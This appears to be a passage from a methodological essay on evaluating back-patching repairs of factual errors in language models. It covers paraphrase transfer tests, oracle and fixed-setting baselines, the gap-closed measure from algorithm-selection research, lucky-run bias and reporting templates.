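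Studying only the questions a model first got wrong can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the least active ones became more active. Some of those neurons probably had low readings by chance and would have had higher readings later even without treatment. Similarly, a model that samples its answers will correctly answer some of the questions it first got wrong on a second attempt with no edit. Rerunning the unedited model on the failed questions measures this effect. With greedy decoding, the number of new correct answers should be close to zero.

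### A second wording of the same question

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend selecting on one set of data and testing on another. If a study uses the same layer and strength for every question, it can test them on questions it didn't use to choose them. If it chooses them just for the question about "Imagine", the closest equivalent is to test them on the same question in different words, such as "The person married to the performer of Imagine is".

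This suggests a paraphrase test. The researchers find every pair that corrects the first wording and apply each of them to the second. Let S(x) be the set of pairs that correct question x, and x′ its second wording. The transfer rate for the question is

(1/|S(x)|) Σₐ Y(x′, a), summed over the pairs a in S(x),

and the overall rate is the average over questions. The test should include only questions that the model gets wrong in both wordings, because a right answer to an already correct second wording is not a repair. Averaging over all the working pairs avoids an arbitrary choice among them.

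The transfer rate needs a baseline, which is how often the same pairs correct unrelated questions. The figures below are invented.

| Second wording corrected | Unrelated questions corrected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | The pairs work on most questions, so a fixed pair would do |
| 60% | 5% | The pairs suit this particular question |
| 6% | 5% | The first success was mostly an accident of wording |

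A new wording may also change the layer at which the model identifies Lennon. If the model does so two layers later, the original pair of layers could fail even though a neighbouring pair works. The researchers could allow for this by also trying pairs within two layers of the original, as long as they give the baseline the same extra attempts.

An edit that pushes the model towards one answer regardless of the question would pass the test, because both wordings have the same answer. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question or running the wrong-answer control can expose such an edit.

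The borrowed-layer control by Nelwan and Wicaksono is related, but it takes the layer chosen for one question and uses it on a different question with the same target answer. It therefore tests whether the choice works for other questions, while the paraphrase test checks whether it was reliable for the original question.

### How much of the gap a selector closes

A selector should be compared with the best fixed setting as well as with the oracle. Research on algorithm selection has a standard way to do this. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) describe two contests in which entrants' systems had to predict which program would do best on each instance of a hard computational problem. The organisers placed each entry on a scale between the single best solver, which is one program used throughout, and the virtual best solver, which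 is the oracle. For fix rates, the equivalent measure is

gap closed = (selector − best fixed) / (oracle − best fixed).

It is 1 for a selector that matches the oracle, 0 for one that only matches the fixed setting, and negative for one that does worse.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how well a method appears to work. For questions about cognitive enhancement, one of the traits in the persona study, Nelwan and Wicaksono's predictor raised the probability of the target answer in Llama by 33.5 percentage points, compared with 38.9 for the oracle and 29.9 for the fixed set. Measured from zero, the predictor recovers 33.5 / 38.9, or 86%, of the oracle's gain. But the fixed set already achieves most of that gain using the same layers for every question, and the predictor closes only (33.5 − 29.9) / (38.9 − 29.9), or 40%, of the gap between the fixed set and the oracle.

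The data used to choose the fixed setting also matter. *ASlib* (2015), a public library of algorithm-selection problems, defines the single best solver as the one that does best over the whole data set. Lindauer and colleagues instead choose it on the training instances. Their definition is better for a repair study because it gives the fixed setting no unfair advantage over the selector.

In the 2017 contest, the best entry closed 62% of the gap on average, and two of the eight entries did worse than always using the single best program. The field already had years of experience and features designed for each kind of problem, so a first selector for back-patching might reasonably close much less.

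The measure can take extreme values when the oracle barely beats the fixed setting. For conscientiousness in Aya, the predictor gained 26.2 points, the fixed setting 39.2 and the oracle 40.3, so the predictor closed about −1,200% of the gap. Reporting the three rates alongside the ratio prevents this confusion.

A single split can mislead too. The 2017 contest used one split for each task, and the winning entry did exceptionally well on one task. Lindauer and colleagues reran the entry on that task with 1,500 random seeds and found about a 0.5% chance of scoring that well. With its median score on the task, the entry would have finished third overall instead of first. A back-patching study can guard against this by repeating the split with different entities in each part, retraining the selector with several seeds and reporting how much the results vary.

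### When the oracle picks lucky runs

The gap to the oracle is also meaningful only if the oracle's score is a fair target. When outputs are random, lucky draws inflate that score, as in Chen's example of ten models. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured this bias for programs that behave randomly.

They ran 21 randomised programs 50 times each on 50 logic problems. The score was the average running time in seconds, with an unsolved problem counting as ten times the time limit, so lower scores are better.

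| Choice of program | Score |
|---|---|
| Single best program for all problems | 21,350 |
| Program with the best average on each problem | 8,367 |
| Fastest single run on each problem | 5,961 |

About 15% of the apparent gap between the single best program and the usual oracle came from picking lucky runs. This bias grew with the number of programs and shrank when the researchers averaged more runs of each.

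According to Cameron and colleagues, one run is usually enough for a deterministic program, and the same goes for back-patching with greedy decoding. The oracle rate is then exact for the prompts tested, although it still includes accidental successes.

If answers are sampled, choosing the setting that produced a correct answer favors lucky runs and inflates the score. The researchers could run every setting several times on each question, choose the best setting using half of the runs, and score it on the other half. Greedy decoding can produce a milder form of this bias if numerical differences between runs change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so the researchers should rerun at least the successful settings.

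The bias also matters if the claim is about a question in general and not about one exact prompt. The wording is then a source of chance variation, like the random seed, and an oracle that checks only one wording may pick a pair that works on that wording by chance. The paraphrase test measures this effect.

### Ranking a choice among all the alternatives

Researchers sometimes propose a rule for choosing layers and show that the chosen layers improve a model. This leaves open whether other layers would have done just as well. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, answered that question for an image classifier by testing every possible choice.

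The classifier had seven groups of layers and misclassified 453 of 10,000 test images. Pasichnyk's repair method retrained only three of the groups. To choose them, it measured the gradient in each group (roughly, how strongly the error responds to small changes in that group's weights) on the images that the classifier got wrong, and took the groups with the largest values. An earlier version of the paper claimed that this rule identifies the layers to repair.

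There are only 35 ways to choose three groups from seven, so Pasichnyk ran the same repair on all of them.

| Choice of three groups | Errors fixed minus new errors |
|---|---|
| Best of the 35 | +18 |
| The rule's choice (11th) | +7 |
| Average of the 35 | about +2 |
| Worst of the 35 | −20 |

A random choice would rank 11th or better 31% of the time, and Pasichnyk withdrew the claim. Part of the ranking held up, because choices that included the group with the largest gradient fixed a net 6.2 errors on average, compared with a net loss of 1.4 for the rest. Several of the most harmful choices combined groups with small gradients, so the rule may be more useful for avoiding damage than for finding the best repair.

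The study retrained weights instead of editing hidden states, and even the best choice raised accuracy by only 0.18 points. That gain is also somewhat inflated, because it is the highest of 35 scores on the same test images. But the comparison is easy to copy. If someone proposes a fixed pair for back-patching based on where the model usually identifies the performer, they can finish the full sweep and then rank that pair among all 496 by its fix rate on the test questions. A randomly chosen pair would rank 24th or better about 5% of the time. If the rule picks a different pair for each question, the random-setting rate is the natural baseline.

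### What to report

The main results of the rerun fit in five rows.

| Rate | Measured on | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random-setting rate | Test failures | Average over all 496 pairs |
| Fixed-setting fix rate | Test failures | Best pair on the development part |
| Selector's fix rate | Test failures | Selector trained on the development part |
| Oracle fix rate | Test failures | Any pair that works, found with the answer key |
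| Break rates | Initially correct test questions | Random pairs, the same fixed pair and the same selector |

The report can omit the oracle's break rate, which will almost always be zero. It should include the number of pairs, the token position, the decoding method, and the results of the random-edit and wrong-answer controls for the same number of attempts. Questions that share an entity are likely to succeed or fail together, so confidence intervals should come from resampling entities instead of individual questions.

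Publishing the full table of successes and failures would be better still. For 351 questions and 496 pairs, the table has 174,096 entries, each a zero or a one, and fits in about 22 kilobytes. Other researchers could use it to calculate the success densities, the best fixed pair and the curve for smaller grids without repeating the experiment. *ASlib* already provides tables like this for algorithm selection.

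An accurate sentence about an oracle rate gives the size of the grid and mentions the answer key. For the original result at "Imagine" in LLaMA 2 7B, assuming a sweep over every pair, it could read:

"For 144 of the 351 failed questions (41%), at least one of 496 layer pairs gave the correct answer. We found these pairs by checking every output against the answer key."

The 100% for initially correct questions needs similar care:

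"For each of the 388 questions the model had answered correctly, at least one patch left the answer correct. We did not measure how often a given patch breaks a correct answer."

A study with a fixed pair and a selector could summarise its results in three sentences (these numbers are invented):

"On new entities and relations, a random pair corrected 4% of failures, the fixed pair we had chosen in advance 12%, and our selector 18%. At least one of the 496 pairs corrected the answer in 42% of failures, so the selector closed 20% of the gap between the fixed pair and the oracle. The fixed pair broke 6% of initially correct answers and the selector broke 3%."

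Later papers that cite the original result can be accurate in one sentence:

Biran and colleagues used the answer key to choose the layers for each failed question, and found a back-patch that produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of them.
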